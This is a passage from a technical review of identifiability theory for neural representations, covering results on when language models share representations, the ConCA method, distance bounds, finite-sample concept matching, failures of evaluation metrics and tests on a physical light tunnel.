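*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different widths. Without diversity, some directions in the activations may have no effect on the predictions. Suppose f(x) has three coordinates, but the token vectors differ only in the first two. The third coordinate could then be the square of the first, or the length of the text, without changing any probability.

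The paper proves that two models give the same probabilities if and only if an invertible linear map relates the parts of their representations that affect predictions. The dimension of this part therefore depends only on the distribution. The remaining directions can differ in any way.

Directions that do not affect the next token can still matter if a model feeds its activations back into itself instead of writing out a token. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that the activations of even an optimal next-token predictor can drift in these directions, so good predictions do not guarantee that this kind of "continuous thought" is reliable.

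Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties must be the same in all models with the same probabilities. Let s be a passage and q the question "Is the text written in English?" Suppose that adding the question changes the activations in a linear way:

f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + a,

where B and a depend on the question but not on the passage. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" are then

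(g(yes) − g(no))·(B f(s) + a),

which is a linear function of f(s). A linear probe on the passage alone can therefore predict how the model would answer the question.

If f(x) = A f̃(x), substituting this into the first equation gives f̃(s followed by q) = A⁻¹BA f̃(s) + A⁻¹a, so the second model has the same property with a different matrix. Therefore, either all models with these probabilities have the property or none do. Without diversity, this conclusion holds only if the property lies in the directions that affect predictions.

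The theorem does not show that any such property exists, and it would also hold for arbitrary strings. The probe predicts the model's answer, which may be wrong about the passage.

Another familiar pattern is that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". These vectors are parallel in the directions that affect predictions exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are the same multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every context. All models with the same probabilities therefore share this pattern in those directions, but the vectors need not be parallel in the full space.

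Published plots nevertheless often show parallel vectors in the full space. Marconato and colleagues infer that equal probabilities alone cannot explain this. The models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or training may tend to produce representations that vary little in the unused directions.

### From shared representations to hidden concepts

Two models can agree without either having found the concepts behind the text. To make that connection, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden discrete concepts c produce both the context and the next token:

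p(x, y) = Σ p(x|c) p(y|c) p(c),

where the sum runs over all settings of the concepts. A setting might be "French, legal, formal". The concepts can depend on each other in any way, and different settings may produce the same text.

This model requires the context x and the next token y to be independent once we know the concepts c. The concepts must therefore include everything in the context that affects the next token. In "the turtle pulled its head into its …", they include the grammar and the fact that the sentence is about a turtle's head. A complete list would be much longer than the list of concepts people usually want to find.

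The link to the activations comes from Bayes' rule. For any setting c with non-zero probability,

log p(y|x) = log p(y|c) + log p(c|x) − log p(c|x, y).

Take the average of this equation over all settings, weighted by p(c|y), and subtract the same average for the reference token. The left-hand side is then the log-ratio from the earlier proof, so

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = Σ [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + constant − remainder.

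The constant depends on the tokens but not on the context, and the remainder contains the terms in log p(c|x, y). With M tokens, we can invert the matrix of token differences as before. The last-layer activations are then a linear mixture of the log-posteriors log p(c|x), apart from a constant and the remainder. A log-posterior is the log-probability that a setting c is the true one, given the context x.

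Liu and colleagues give three conditions under which they consider the remainder negligible:

- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- The M + 1 tokens in the proof, taken one at a time, give nearly the same distribution over concepts.
- Replacing one of these tokens with another changes log p(c|x, y) by at most a small amount δ.

The last condition is a serious problem. By Bayes' rule, replacing y₀ with y changes log p(c|x, y₀) by

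[log p(y|c) − log p(y₀|c)] − [log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x)].

The first bracket does not depend on the context, so if the whole expression is at most δ in size for every setting and context, the second bracket can vary by at most 2δ between contexts. With δ = 0.1, changing the context could change the odds of "shell" against "engine" by at most 22 per cent, whereas real contexts change them by orders of magnitude.

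These log-odds determine f(x), so the activations would barely vary either. The remainder would be small, but so would the variation that the theorem is supposed to explain. Liu and colleagues apply the condition to the "relevant" settings, which would avoid this consequence, but the condition would then no longer bound the remainder, which is an average over all settings. They also state an exact version for the case where the context and next token fully determine the concepts, but the remainder then generally contains the logarithm of zero.

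The formula with the remainder is still correct when all the probabilities are positive. Even without the remainder, it would not identify individual concepts. Suppose c consists of "French" and "legal", which gives four settings. The pair "French" and "exactly one of French and legal" describes the same four settings. The list of four log-posteriors is the same under both descriptions, so we could recover it and still not know which pair of concepts is right.

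Other assumptions about text can rule out this ambiguity. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) assumes that text comes from a hierarchy of discrete selections. Under a further condition, it proves that the distribution of text determines each concept up to renaming its values. The proof uses statistical dependence to find which observed variables share a concept, then repeats this one level up. This theorem is about the text, so it does not show where a language model represents the concepts.

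### Tests with pairs of texts

If activations are linear mixtures of log-posteriors, changing one yes-or-no concept should move the activations in one direction. This would explain why the vector from "man" to "woman" resembles the vector from "king" to "queen", and why linear probes can detect concepts.

Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models with 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in one concept. For every concept, they computed the difference in activations and trained a linear classifier. They then normalised the matrix of differences and the matrix of classifier weights, and multiplied the two. The product was close to the identity matrix, so each classifier's weights aligned with its own concept's difference and not with the others.

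This is weak evidence for the theorem. A classifier that separates two groups of activations tends to point along the difference between them, which makes the diagonal entries large. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so the other entries are small. The test supports the claim that distinct linear directions exist, but not that they encode log-posteriors.

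### Concept Component Analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, turn this theory into an unsupervised method called ConCA. Their theorem replaces the list of joint settings with separate log-posteriors for each concept:

f(x) ≈ A[log p(z₁|x); …; log p(zₙ|x)] + b.

This is a much shorter list. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 joint settings but only 40 separate log-posteriors.

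The theorem keeps the diversity condition and assumes that the context alone almost determines the concepts. It also requires different tokens to give increasingly similar distributions over concepts as the remaining uncertainty about the concepts shrinks. But A is built from the differences between those distributions, so this second requirement can shrink the useful part of the formula along with the error.

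ConCA tries to undo the mixture with an autoencoder:

1. A linear encoder turns the activations into a list ẑ, which should estimate the log-posteriors. A regularisation step, such as layer normalisation, reduces overfitting.
2. A linear decoder rebuilds the activations from ẑ.
3. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on an approximation of exp(ẑ).

An SAE applies sparsity directly to the features, so that most are zero. In ConCA, a value of zero would mean that a concept has probability 1, so the method applies sparsity after converting the values back towards probabilities. The exact exponential made training unstable, so ConCA uses smoother functions such as SoftPlus instead.

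The theory does not guarantee that this recovers the right log-posteriors. Many linear mixtures fit the same activations. Liu and colleagues argue that sparsity can select one, citing theorems on sparse dictionary learning. But those theorems require most of the codes to be zero, and here the probabilities should be sparse, not their logarithms.

The paper's main penalty adds up the probabilities. The probabilities of a concept's possible values add up to 1, so a complete list of true posteriors always totals the number of concepts. With the exact exponential, the penalty would therefore be the same for every such list and could not favour the right concepts over another set of valid posteriors.

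The team trained ConCA on 200 million tokens of text and compared it with three kinds of SAE, using three sizes of Pythia and two other small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. For each concept in the 27 pairs, they measured the correlation between an unsupervised feature and the output of a supervised linear probe. The correlation was about 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version of ConCA, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the SAEs. Only one kind of SAE had a lower reconstruction error than ConCA.

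The design of this comparison favours ConCA. The probe's output and a ConCA feature are both linear functions of the activations, apart from ConCA's normalisation. A TopK SAE sets its smaller features to zero, which lowers the correlation even if a feature points in the right direction. Scoring the SAE features before they are zeroed would show how much of the gap the zeroing explains.

The downstream tests depend less on the theorem. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on the extracted features for 113 yes-or-no tasks, using 4 to 128 examples per task. ConCA often did better than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also did better on nearly all of the eight datasets that tested a change in distribution, such as translated text or randomly inserted letters. This makes ConCA promising as a source of features, but it does not show that the features are log-posteriors.

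### When probabilities are only nearly equal

The linear map between two models depends on their probabilities being exactly equal, but trained models never match exactly. They also give every text a probability above zero, so they cannot exactly reproduce a distribution in which some texts never occur.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can assign almost the same probabilities but have very different representations. They measure how close the probabilities are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Standard training minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model.

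This is because the KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, but the linear-map proof uses all the log-odds. Suppose two models both give "shell" a probability of 0.999, but one gives "engine" a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion. The log-odds of "engine" differ by 6.9, but this difference adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models that exploit this. They rearrange the token vectors in the second model and move the activations so that each text stays close to its most likely token. Making the token vectors longer makes both models more confident, so the other tokens matter less and less:

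| Length of token vectors | KL divergence | Average correlation after best linear alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The team found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers with only two activations in the last layer. In one training run, the "truck" images lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". The two classifiers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation after alignment was only 0.55. This shows that equally good models can have different representations. But the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so the result doesn't show that models with nearly identical distributions differ this way in practice.

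A small distance between the two models' distributions does guarantee similar representations if the distance is measured more strictly. The stricter measure compares how the models' log-probabilities vary across inputs and takes the worst case over tokens, so unlikely tokens count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity.

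For a model with 768 activations, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065. Even the image classifiers, with M = 2, had a distance of about 1.55, far above the 0.25 they would need. In experiments on simple synthetic data, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations, so the relationship between distance and similarity may be useful even when the distance is too large for the bound to be informative.

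The choice of distance also matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher model's outputs. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student trained with KL divergence can match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could find in the teacher. Students trained to match differences between logits, the scores before conversion to probabilities, preserved these concepts better. The experiments used synthetic data and images, not language models.

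## Do the guarantees hold with finite data and imperfect models?

Most identifiability theorems assume unlimited data and a model that fits it exactly. Real datasets are finite, and training may stop at an imperfect solution. The theorems' other assumptions may also be false, and the score researchers use to check the result may be misleading.

Explicit bounds exist for some finite-sample problems. Other theorems allow trained models to differ slightly, but most assume that training has found an optimal solution. The distance bound by Nielsen and colleagues instead applies to any two models, however they were trained, but it was uninformative at the distances they measured. Evidence about the effects of false assumptions comes mostly from experiments.

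### Matching concepts to variables with few labels

*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* bounds the number of concept labels its method needs. In the first stage, a causal representation learning method (one that looks for hidden causes) takes unlabelled data and returns variables M₁, …, M_d, each of which should match one true factor. In the second stage, people label some examples, and a regression finds which variable corresponds to which concept.

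Suppose M₁ follows light, M₂ shell size and M₃ water colour, and someone has measured the shell in 100 photographs. The regression predicts shell size from all three variables at once by minimising

average squared error + λ√p (‖β¹‖ + ‖β²‖ + ‖β³‖),

where βʲ holds the p coefficients for variable Mⱼ. There can be several coefficients per variable because the regression may use functions such as its square to capture a curved relationship. The penalty, a "group lasso", pushes whole groups of coefficients to zero, and the largest group left should belong to M₂. If two concepts pick the same variable, a final step finds the best one-to-one matching.

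The following number of labels is sufficient:

n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p ln(d/δ)) + 8 ln(d/δ)) / E².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the labels, δ is the acceptable probability of any wrong match, and c grows with the correlation between variables. E is the error allowed in a group of coefficients. To guarantee the right match, E must be less than half the size of the true group.

About 2,500 labels give a 95 per cent chance that every match is right when there are ten variables with variance 1, one coefficient each, a true coefficient of 1, label noise of 0.1 and correlations of at most 0.036. With 1,000 variables, the number of labels needed rises only to about 4,500, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of variables.

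The theorem requires the correlation between any two variables to be below 1/14, or about 0.07. Anyone can check this assumption by computing the correlations, which is unusual in this field. But it excludes many ordinary cases, such as shell size and flipper length in turtles of different ages.

A more serious assumption is that the first stage has separated the factors perfectly. The bound is on the number of labels and does not cover the unlabelled data or the training of the first stage. The paper also proposes a more flexible regression that allows any invertible relationship between a variable and its concept, but this version is guaranteed to find the right matching only as the number of labels goes to infinity.

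In the experiments, the results depended heavily on the first stage. The data were rendered images of 3D objects and simulated time series with ten hidden factors, and the results are averages over 50 random seeds. The table gives the results for linear regression, with R² measured between each concept and its matched variable.

| Data | First-stage method | Wrong matches with 20 labels | Wrong matches with 1,000 labels | R² with 10,000 labels |
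|---|---|---|---|---|
| time series | DMS-VAE | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| time series | iVAE | 41% | 2% | 0.28 |
| rendered objects | CITRIS-VAE | 34% | 0% | 0.44 |
| rendered objects | iVAE | 24% | 0% | 0.48 |

With a good first stage, 20 labels were enough, so the bound looks very conservative. The matching also worked at correlations above the theorem's limit. But for iVAE on the time series, the matched variables explained only 28 per cent of the variation, even with 10,000 labels and every match correct. Replacing the linear regression with a neural network raised this to just 31 per cent. More labels can't recover information that the first stage has lost or spread across several variables.

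The conference version of the paper reports that the method's concepts contain fewer impurities than those of other concept bottleneck models and are often more accurate, even when concepts are strongly correlated. These results support the method, but in a setting the finite-sample theorem does not cover.

Finite-sample results also exist for unlabelled data, but for different models. *Identifiability and Estimation in High-Dimensional Nonparametric Latent Structure Models* (Lyu and Yang, 2025) proves that, for data with a suitable hidden structure, the number of examples needed to estimate the distribution grows only polynomially with its dimension. It also analyses how small errors affect the recovered components.

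### Searching for an estimator instead of proving a theorem

In *Computational Identifiability*, Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) propose replacing the proof with a search. They study causal effects, such as a drug's effect on recovery, rather than hidden concepts. They choose a prior, a probability distribution over possible causal models. They then simulate many datasets of the size they expect to have, each with a known answer, and train a network to predict the answer from the dataset.

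A quantity θ is ε-δ-identifiable if some estimator φ in the chosen class satisfies

P(|θ − φ(data)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the estimate must be within 0.1 of the truth in at least 95 per cent of cases, averaged over the prior. The definition therefore includes finite data, and the search can handle mixtures of data that no theorem covers.

In one experiment, the quantity was the effect of a treatment on an individual, which varied between people because of a hidden variable. Each dataset had 100 observations. The search succeeded only when some of the data showed what would have happened to the same individual under the opposite treatment. Pairs of different people with the same observed trait did not help.

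The same experiment shows that the result depends heavily on the search. One network architecture reached an R² of 0.89, but another reached only 0.47 on the same task. Increasing the dataset from 100 to 1,000 observations could also make the estimates of individual effects substantially worse. An ideal estimator could ignore the extra 900, so the search was at fault rather than a lack of information. Bynum and colleagues accept this dependence as part of the definition. A successful search shows that a good estimator exists for that prior, but a failed search doesn't show that none exists.

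Concepts can also count as identifiable because of the prior rather than the data. For example, an estimator cannot detect a rotation of two independent Gaussian concepts from photographs. But if the prior allows only angles within five degrees of zero, an estimator that assumes no rotation will always be nearly right, so the concepts count as identifiable for a moderate ε.

Applying the idea to photographs would require a prior over everything that turns concepts into pixels. Bynum and colleagues have not studied high-dimensional data, so it is unclear whether the search would be practical on such data.

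### Allowing a small error

In their work on statistical and structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues keep the theorem but relax its conclusion. Near-identifiability no longer requires r₁ = h∘r₂ exactly for two training runs that both minimise the expected loss. Some simple transformation h only has to satisfy

‖r₁(x) − h(r₂(x))‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x.

The main theorem splits a network into an encoder r and the remaining layers q. It assumes that any two best solutions give the same outputs, so q₁(r₁(x)) = q₂(r₂(x)). If we can invert q₁, then r₁(x) = q₁⁻¹(q₂(r₂(x))), so q₁⁻¹∘q₂ maps the second representation to the first.

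Now suppose each q stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, which makes it locally *bi-Lipschitz*. The translation can then change small distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that preserves distances exactly can only rotate, reflect or shift the space, and a map that nearly preserves them must be close to one of these. The theorem makes this precise with

ε = c√(2L + L²) · Δ,

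where c and Δ do not depend on L. Because of the square root, the tolerance shrinks slowly. Reducing L from 0.1 to 0.01 makes ε only about three times smaller.

Because q can be nonlinear, this extends the result by Roeder and colleagues to earlier layers. But the remaining layers must not discard anything the earlier layer represents. If two photographs differ only in lighting, and the later layers ignore lighting, q shrinks the distance between their representations to zero and the condition fails. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but note that common ways of stabilising training push networks towards it.

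The theorem applies even if an autoencoder is too small to reconstruct its inputs perfectly, provided that all its best solutions produce the same reconstructions. But both runs must reach a best solution for unlimited data. The tolerance ε allows for distortion by the later layers, not for the effect of stopping training early. Nelson and colleagues leave finite samples and imperfect optimisation to future work.

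### Independent component analysis after training

A rotation can still mix every concept, so after training, Nelson and colleagues whiten the representation, which removes correlations between coordinates and gives each the same variance. They then use linear ICA to choose a rotation. If the ICA step has a clear optimum, different runs produce nearly the same coordinates up to order and sign, with a new error of Kε + K′ε² for constants K and K′.

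This makes the coordinates repeatable, but they might still be the wrong concepts. Another theorem shows that they match the true factors if the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly, and the true mixing function also nearly preserves distances.

A white square moving across a black image meets the last condition because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the square can also grow, a step changes more pixels when the square is large, so the mixing preserves distances only approximately, and only over a limited range of sizes. In the aquarium, we could choose units to compensate for light affecting more pixels than shell size does, but not if the difference varied from one photograph to the next.

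To test repeatability, the team compared pairs of separately trained models and measured the average mismatch between their representations as a fraction of the representation's diameter. For Pythia-160M, the mismatch was 0.219 with the best reordering, 0.150 with the best rotation and 0.131 with the best linear map. ICA reached 0.202 without using any pairing between the models' activations. Its improvement over the best reordering was a quarter of that from the best rotation. For two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, ICA achieved 38 and 59 per cent of the best rotation's improvement.

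More than half of Pythia's original mismatch remained after the best linear map, although the paper calls the linear alignment of language models excellent. The masked autoencoders aligned much better, with a remaining mismatch of 0.048 or less.

The team then tested recovery on three sets of rendered images with known factors. Their measure of modularity is high when each coordinate encodes only one factor. ICA raised the modularity of an ordinary autoencoder from 0.34 to 0.79 on simple shapes, from 0.37 to 0.71 on images of a living room and from 0.41 to 0.64 on images of a kitchen. These scores matched or beat the specialised methods in the comparison. However, the team used the true factors to choose each model's settings, so these are best-case scores.

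Finally, they applied the recipe to a large model of microscope images of cells. A classifier had to tell whether a gene had been disrupted in cells from plates it had not been trained on. For six genes, ICA improved the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) by 0.004 to 0.025 over whitening alone. A random rotation did worse than whitening alone for five of the six, so the choice of rotation mattered. This is useful evidence that ICA separates biological signals from differences between plates, but without known factors to compare against, it can't show that any coordinate is a true biological factor.

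### When the score is wrong

Even with known factors, a high score may not mean that a model has recovered them. Suppose shell size z₁ and flipper length z₂ have a correlation of 0.9, and a model learns shell size twice:

ẑ₁ = z₁ and ẑ₂ = z₁.

The MCC pairs ẑ₁ with shell size (correlation 1) and ẑ₂ with flipper length (correlation 0.9). The score is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, although the model never isolated flipper length. The average R² is also high, at 0.905, because shell size explains all of its own variation and 0.9² = 81 per cent of the variation in flipper length. We could expose the failure by testing the model only on the part of flipper length that shell size does not predict, because the model captures none of that part.

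Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the standard measures systematically. They built representations directly from known factors instead of training models, so any wrong score had to come from the measure. Every measure failed in at least one common setting.

The paper proves that MCC depends on the correlation between factors and argues that it approaches 1 for blended representations as the correlation becomes extreme. For example, if ẑ₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and ẑ₂ = z₁ + 2z₂, the MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. The claim holds for most blends, but with the 45-degree rotation the same increase in correlation lowers the MCC from 0.71 to 0.60, because the difference between two similar factors resembles neither of them. The DCI disentanglement score has the opposite problem and can fall close to zero for a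 blend that preserves all the information.

*Missing factors.* MCC gives a perfect score to a representation that contains only one of ten factors, because it scores only the matched pairs. R² falls in proportion to the number of independent factors lost. The paper gives conflicting accounts of DCI here, reporting a perfect score in one place and a steady decline in another.

A model can omit a factor without losing information if it recovers the other factors that determine it. In an electrical circuit, for example, voltage equals current times resistance, so a model that recovers current and resistance loses nothing by omitting voltage. R² and DCI can recognise a factor that depends on one other factor, but none of the measures recognised one that depends on several.

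MCC and DCI scores can be misleading when a model has more coordinates than there are factors. If a model stores an angle as a sine and a cosine, neither coordinate matches the angle perfectly, so MCC is too low. DCI can be too high. For one kind of linear blend, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors.

When there are many coordinates and too few examples, some coordinates will match a factor by chance. In one test with half as many coordinates as examples, MCC was 0.83 for pure noise. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable whenever the number of coordinates is more than about a tenth of the number of examples.

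That rule is too simple for large models. The paper approximates the score of pure noise as √(2 ln m / n), up to a constant, so the score depends much more on n than on m. For m = 4,096 activations and n = 500 examples, it is about 0.18, even though there are eight times as many activations as examples. A similar calculation gives about 0.16 for matching random directions in the SAEs on Pythia-160M, so the SAEs' similarity of 0.80 between runs was not due to chance. The paper's other recommendation, to report the score of a random representation of the same size, works in all these cases.

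R² was the most reliable measure overall, but it can be equally high whether a representation separates the concepts or blends them linearly. Showing element-wise recovery therefore requires a second measure, and researchers should also check how strongly the true factors are correlated. These results come from constructed representations with continuous factors, so they do not show how often the failures occur in trained models.

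### A test with real light

The true factors were unknown in the image experiments by Zheng and colleagues, and synthetic data usually satisfy a theorem's assumptions by design. A physical system whose inputs the experimenter controls avoids both problems. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) describes two such systems, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel.

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on the light tunnel. The tunnel's five inputs are the brightness of red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarising filters. A camera and several sensors record the result. The total brightness depends only on the difference between the two angles, but reflections from the filters' frames reveal each angle separately. A network trained with the true inputs as labels could recover all five from the images,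 so the images contained enough information to determine them.

The team chose the inputs to match each method's assumptions about the hidden factors, so only the physics of the tunnel could violate the theory. They also ran each method on data from a noise-free simulator. If a method works on the simulated data but fails on the real data, the likely cause is a false assumption about the mixing.

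The first method compares environments that each have an intervention on a different factor. Its MCC was 0.285 on 60,000 real images, compared with 0.891 on simulated images. It also found very different causal graphs in each of five runs on the real data. The method assumes that the same inputs always give the same image, but in the tunnel the lights flicker and the sensors add noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to this noise. Even on simulated data, the recovered graphs contained errors, and the MCC may be slightly inflated because the inputs were correlated.

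A second method looks for factors shared between two sets of measurements. It recovered the colours from the camera and a group of light and current sensors, even though different colours can produce similar readings on those sensors, which violates an assumption of the theory. But it failed to recover a filter's angle from the camera and a sensor that measures the angle almost directly. The part of the model that processed the sensor readings captured the angle, but the part that processed the images did not. The method did about as poorly on simulated data, so noise does not explain the failure.

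The third method, CITRIS, uses sequences with known interventions. The average R² between each group of learned variables and its own factor was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. CITRIS therefore failed even without the noise, although it has done well on more complicated rendered images.

For the last two methods, the team could not tell whether false assumptions or failed optimisation caused the poor results. They searched many training settings, reproduced earlier synthetic experiments and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but could not rule out an unsuitable architecture or too little data. They tested only three methods, partly because few others had usable code. Failure in such a simple system is still a reason to expect trouble in harder ones. Success would have been weaker evidence that the methods work on harder problems, since photographs of animals involve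 much more than five inputs.

The ICA recipe also helped less on real images. On photographs of a robot arm with known factors, ICA raised the autoencoder's modularity only from 0.42 to 0.44, while the best specialised method scored 0.51. The theorem's condition on distances may fail for these images, or training may have reached a poor solution, but the scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

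### Which assumptions can data refute?

Data can refute an assumption only if the assumption rules out some possible observations. The assumptions of linear ICA do this. If the concepts are independent and the mixing is linear, invertible and noise-free, some invertible linear map of the data must make the coordinates independent. If no such map exists, at least one of the assumptions is false. This test no longer works when the mixing can be any invertible function, because the Darmois construction finds independent coordinates for almost any continuous data.

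Knowing the true factors makes more assumptions testable. In the light tunnel, the team can hold the inputs fixed and take several pictures. If the pictures differ, the mixing is not deterministic. Someone with ordinary photographs cannot run this test, because any difference between two pictures might come from another hidden concept.

| Assumption | What would refute it | Are the true factors needed? |
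|---|---|---|
| learned variables have correlations below 1/14 | a higher correlation between any two | no |
| independent concepts, linear mixing without noise | no linear map gives independent coordinates | no |
| independent concepts, any invertible mixing | dependence between the true factors | yes |
| the same factors always give the same observation | different observations with all factors fixed | yes |
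| different factors always give different observations | two settings with the same observation | yes |
| later layers nearly preserve distances | a large change in activations that barely affects the output | no |

A single pair of inputs can refute the last assumption, but no finite set of inputs can show that it holds everywhere. With data from additional environments, researchers can run a similar test by fitting a model to some of the datasets and checking whether the same mixing function explains one they left out. If it does not, either an assumption is false or training failed, and a simulation that satisfies the assumptions can help to tell which.

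## What would a correctness guarantee add to empirical testing?

Researchers can check few of these assumptions on real data, so it is reasonable to ask what a theorem adds to good tests. Supporters argue that a guarantee gives edits a definite meaning, helps predict failures and shows what data to collect. Some guarantees also extend to combinations of concepts that never occurred in training. This last benefit has the most direct evidence, although it comes from simulated images of two balls.

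### Giving edits a definite meaning

Suppose shell size and light are both one standard deviation above average in a photograph, so z = (1, 1). Setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 1), which is a turtle with an average shell in the same bright light. A model with its axes rotated by 45 degrees can fit the data equally well, but its coordinates for this photograph are

(z₁ + z₂)/√2 = √2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2 = 0.

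Setting its first coordinate to zero gives z = (0, 0), so the light changes too. Setting its second coordinate to zero changes nothing. The effect of setting the first coordinate to zero therefore depends on which of two equally good models training happened to produce.

An element-wise guarantee removes most of this ambiguity, because editing one learned coordinate then changes only one concept. It does not determine the size of the change, so someone still has to calibrate the edit on examples. If the learned coordinate is 2z₂ + 5, for instance, setting it to zero makes the light 2.5 standard deviations darker than average.

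Tests can also reveal side effects. Anyone who edits the shell and measures the brightness will notice the rotated axes. But tests reveal only the side effects that someone thinks to measure, whereas the guarantee covers every concept in the model.

Not every use needs such a strong guarantee. In their position paper on interpretability, Joshi and colleagues match three tasks to the weakest guarantee that they think is sufficient:

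| Task | Weakest sufficient guarantee | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| classifying inputs into two groups | up to one invertible linear map and a shift | a straight boundary stays straight |
| steering | block-wise | a concept may occupy a whole subspace |
| editing one piece of knowledge | element-wise | the edit must change one element alone |

This is a proposal, and they list as an open question which guarantees are the weakest that still work in practice for steering and editing. The linear guarantee in the first row holds only for a given boundary, so a classifier could still learn to detect bright light instead of turtles. The second row has a similar limit, because a steering vector from a block that contains both refusal and formality may change both.

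### Predicting failures and choosing data

Methods that pass empirical tests often fail under new conditions. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to language models that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering vectors whose strength is wrong for unfamiliar inputs. They argue that identifiability theory makes such failures predictable, because a theorem specifies which assumption to check and what to expect if that assumption is false. For example, we can predict before training that a sparse shift autoencoder will not separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in its training pairs.

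The same reasoning can help researchers decide what data to collect. When a model's accuracy stops improving, they cannot tell from accuracy alone whether they need more data or different data. For instance, the theorem for Rajendran and colleagues' filtering method can show that the missing dataset is one that selects for light alone. Joshi and colleagues add that guarantees can reduce the number of experiments needed, since they do not depend on model size or computing power.

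So far, the evidence for these benefits in language models is retrospective. Joshi and colleagues explain failures that others had already found and leave testing predictions in advance to future work. In the light tunnel experiment, all three methods had serious failures even though the inputs matched their assumptions about the hidden factors. Collecting the data a theorem requires is not enough if another assumption is false or training goes wrong.

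### New combinations of familiar parts

A model that has seen a turtle near the surface and a jellyfish near the surface, but never both at once, has no general reason to handle the combination correctly. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, prove that it will do so under certain conditions. Their main assumption is that the image is a sum of separate images, one for each object:

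f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

Here z₁ and z₂ describe the two objects, and each can be a single number or a block of numbers. The learned decoder, which turns the coordinates back into an image, must have the same additive form.

To see why this separates the objects, take two balls that move only up and down, so that z₁ and z₂ are their heights. Suppose a learned additive decoder f̂ reconstructs every training image exactly. Let v be the function that translates its coordinates ẑ into the true heights, so that

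f̂(ẑ) = f₁(v₁(ẑ)) + f₂(v₂(ẑ)).

The left-hand side is one function of ẑ₁ plus another of ẑ₂. Differentiating it with respect to ẑ₁ and then ẑ₂ therefore gives zero. Doing the same to the right-hand side gives

f₁″ · ∂₁v₁ · ∂₂v₁ + f₁′ · ∂₁∂₂v₁ + f₂″ · ∂₁v₂ · ∂₂v₂ + f₂′ · ∂₁∂₂v₂ = 0,

where ∂₁ and ∂₂ are derivatives with respect to ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. Each of f₁′, f₁″, f₂′ and f₂″ is a list with one number per pixel value. If no list is a weighted sum of the others, the total can be zero only if every multiplier is zero. In particular, ∂₁v₁ · ∂₂v₁ = 0, so at any given point the first ball's height depends on only one learned coordinate. The same holds for the second ball.

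Lachapelle and colleagues call the condition on the lists "sufficient nonlinearity", and they checked numerically that it holds for simple images of two balls. The condition fails if the decoder is linear, because the second derivatives are then zero, and a rotation fits equally well. The heights can have almost any distribution and do not have to be independent.

This argument applies to each point separately, so the two learned coordinates could swap roles between separate regions of the data. The theorem therefore also requires the set of training positions to be connected and each ball's own image to be different at every position. If an object has several coordinates, the theorem guarantees that the objects are separated, but the coordinates within each object may remain mixed.

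The guarantee for new combinations follows from the sum. For any additive decoder,

f(high, high) = f(high, low) + f(low, high) − f(low, low).

If the training data contain the three combinations on the right, they determine the image with both balls high. The learned decoder satisfies the same equation and agrees with the true decoder on those three images, so it must also agree on the fourth. This works only because the balls have separate coordinates, so "high" for one ball means the same thing wherever the other ball is.

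Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on images in which the two balls were never both in the upper half during training. They compared an additive decoder with an ordinary one, using ten random initialisations. In the table, a score of 100 means a perfect match with the true positions.

| Test images | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
| vertical movement, familiar combinations | 91.5 | 70.6 |
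| vertical movement, both balls in the upper half | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| movement in two directions, independent positions | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| movement in two directions, dependent positions | 99.9 | 78.1 |

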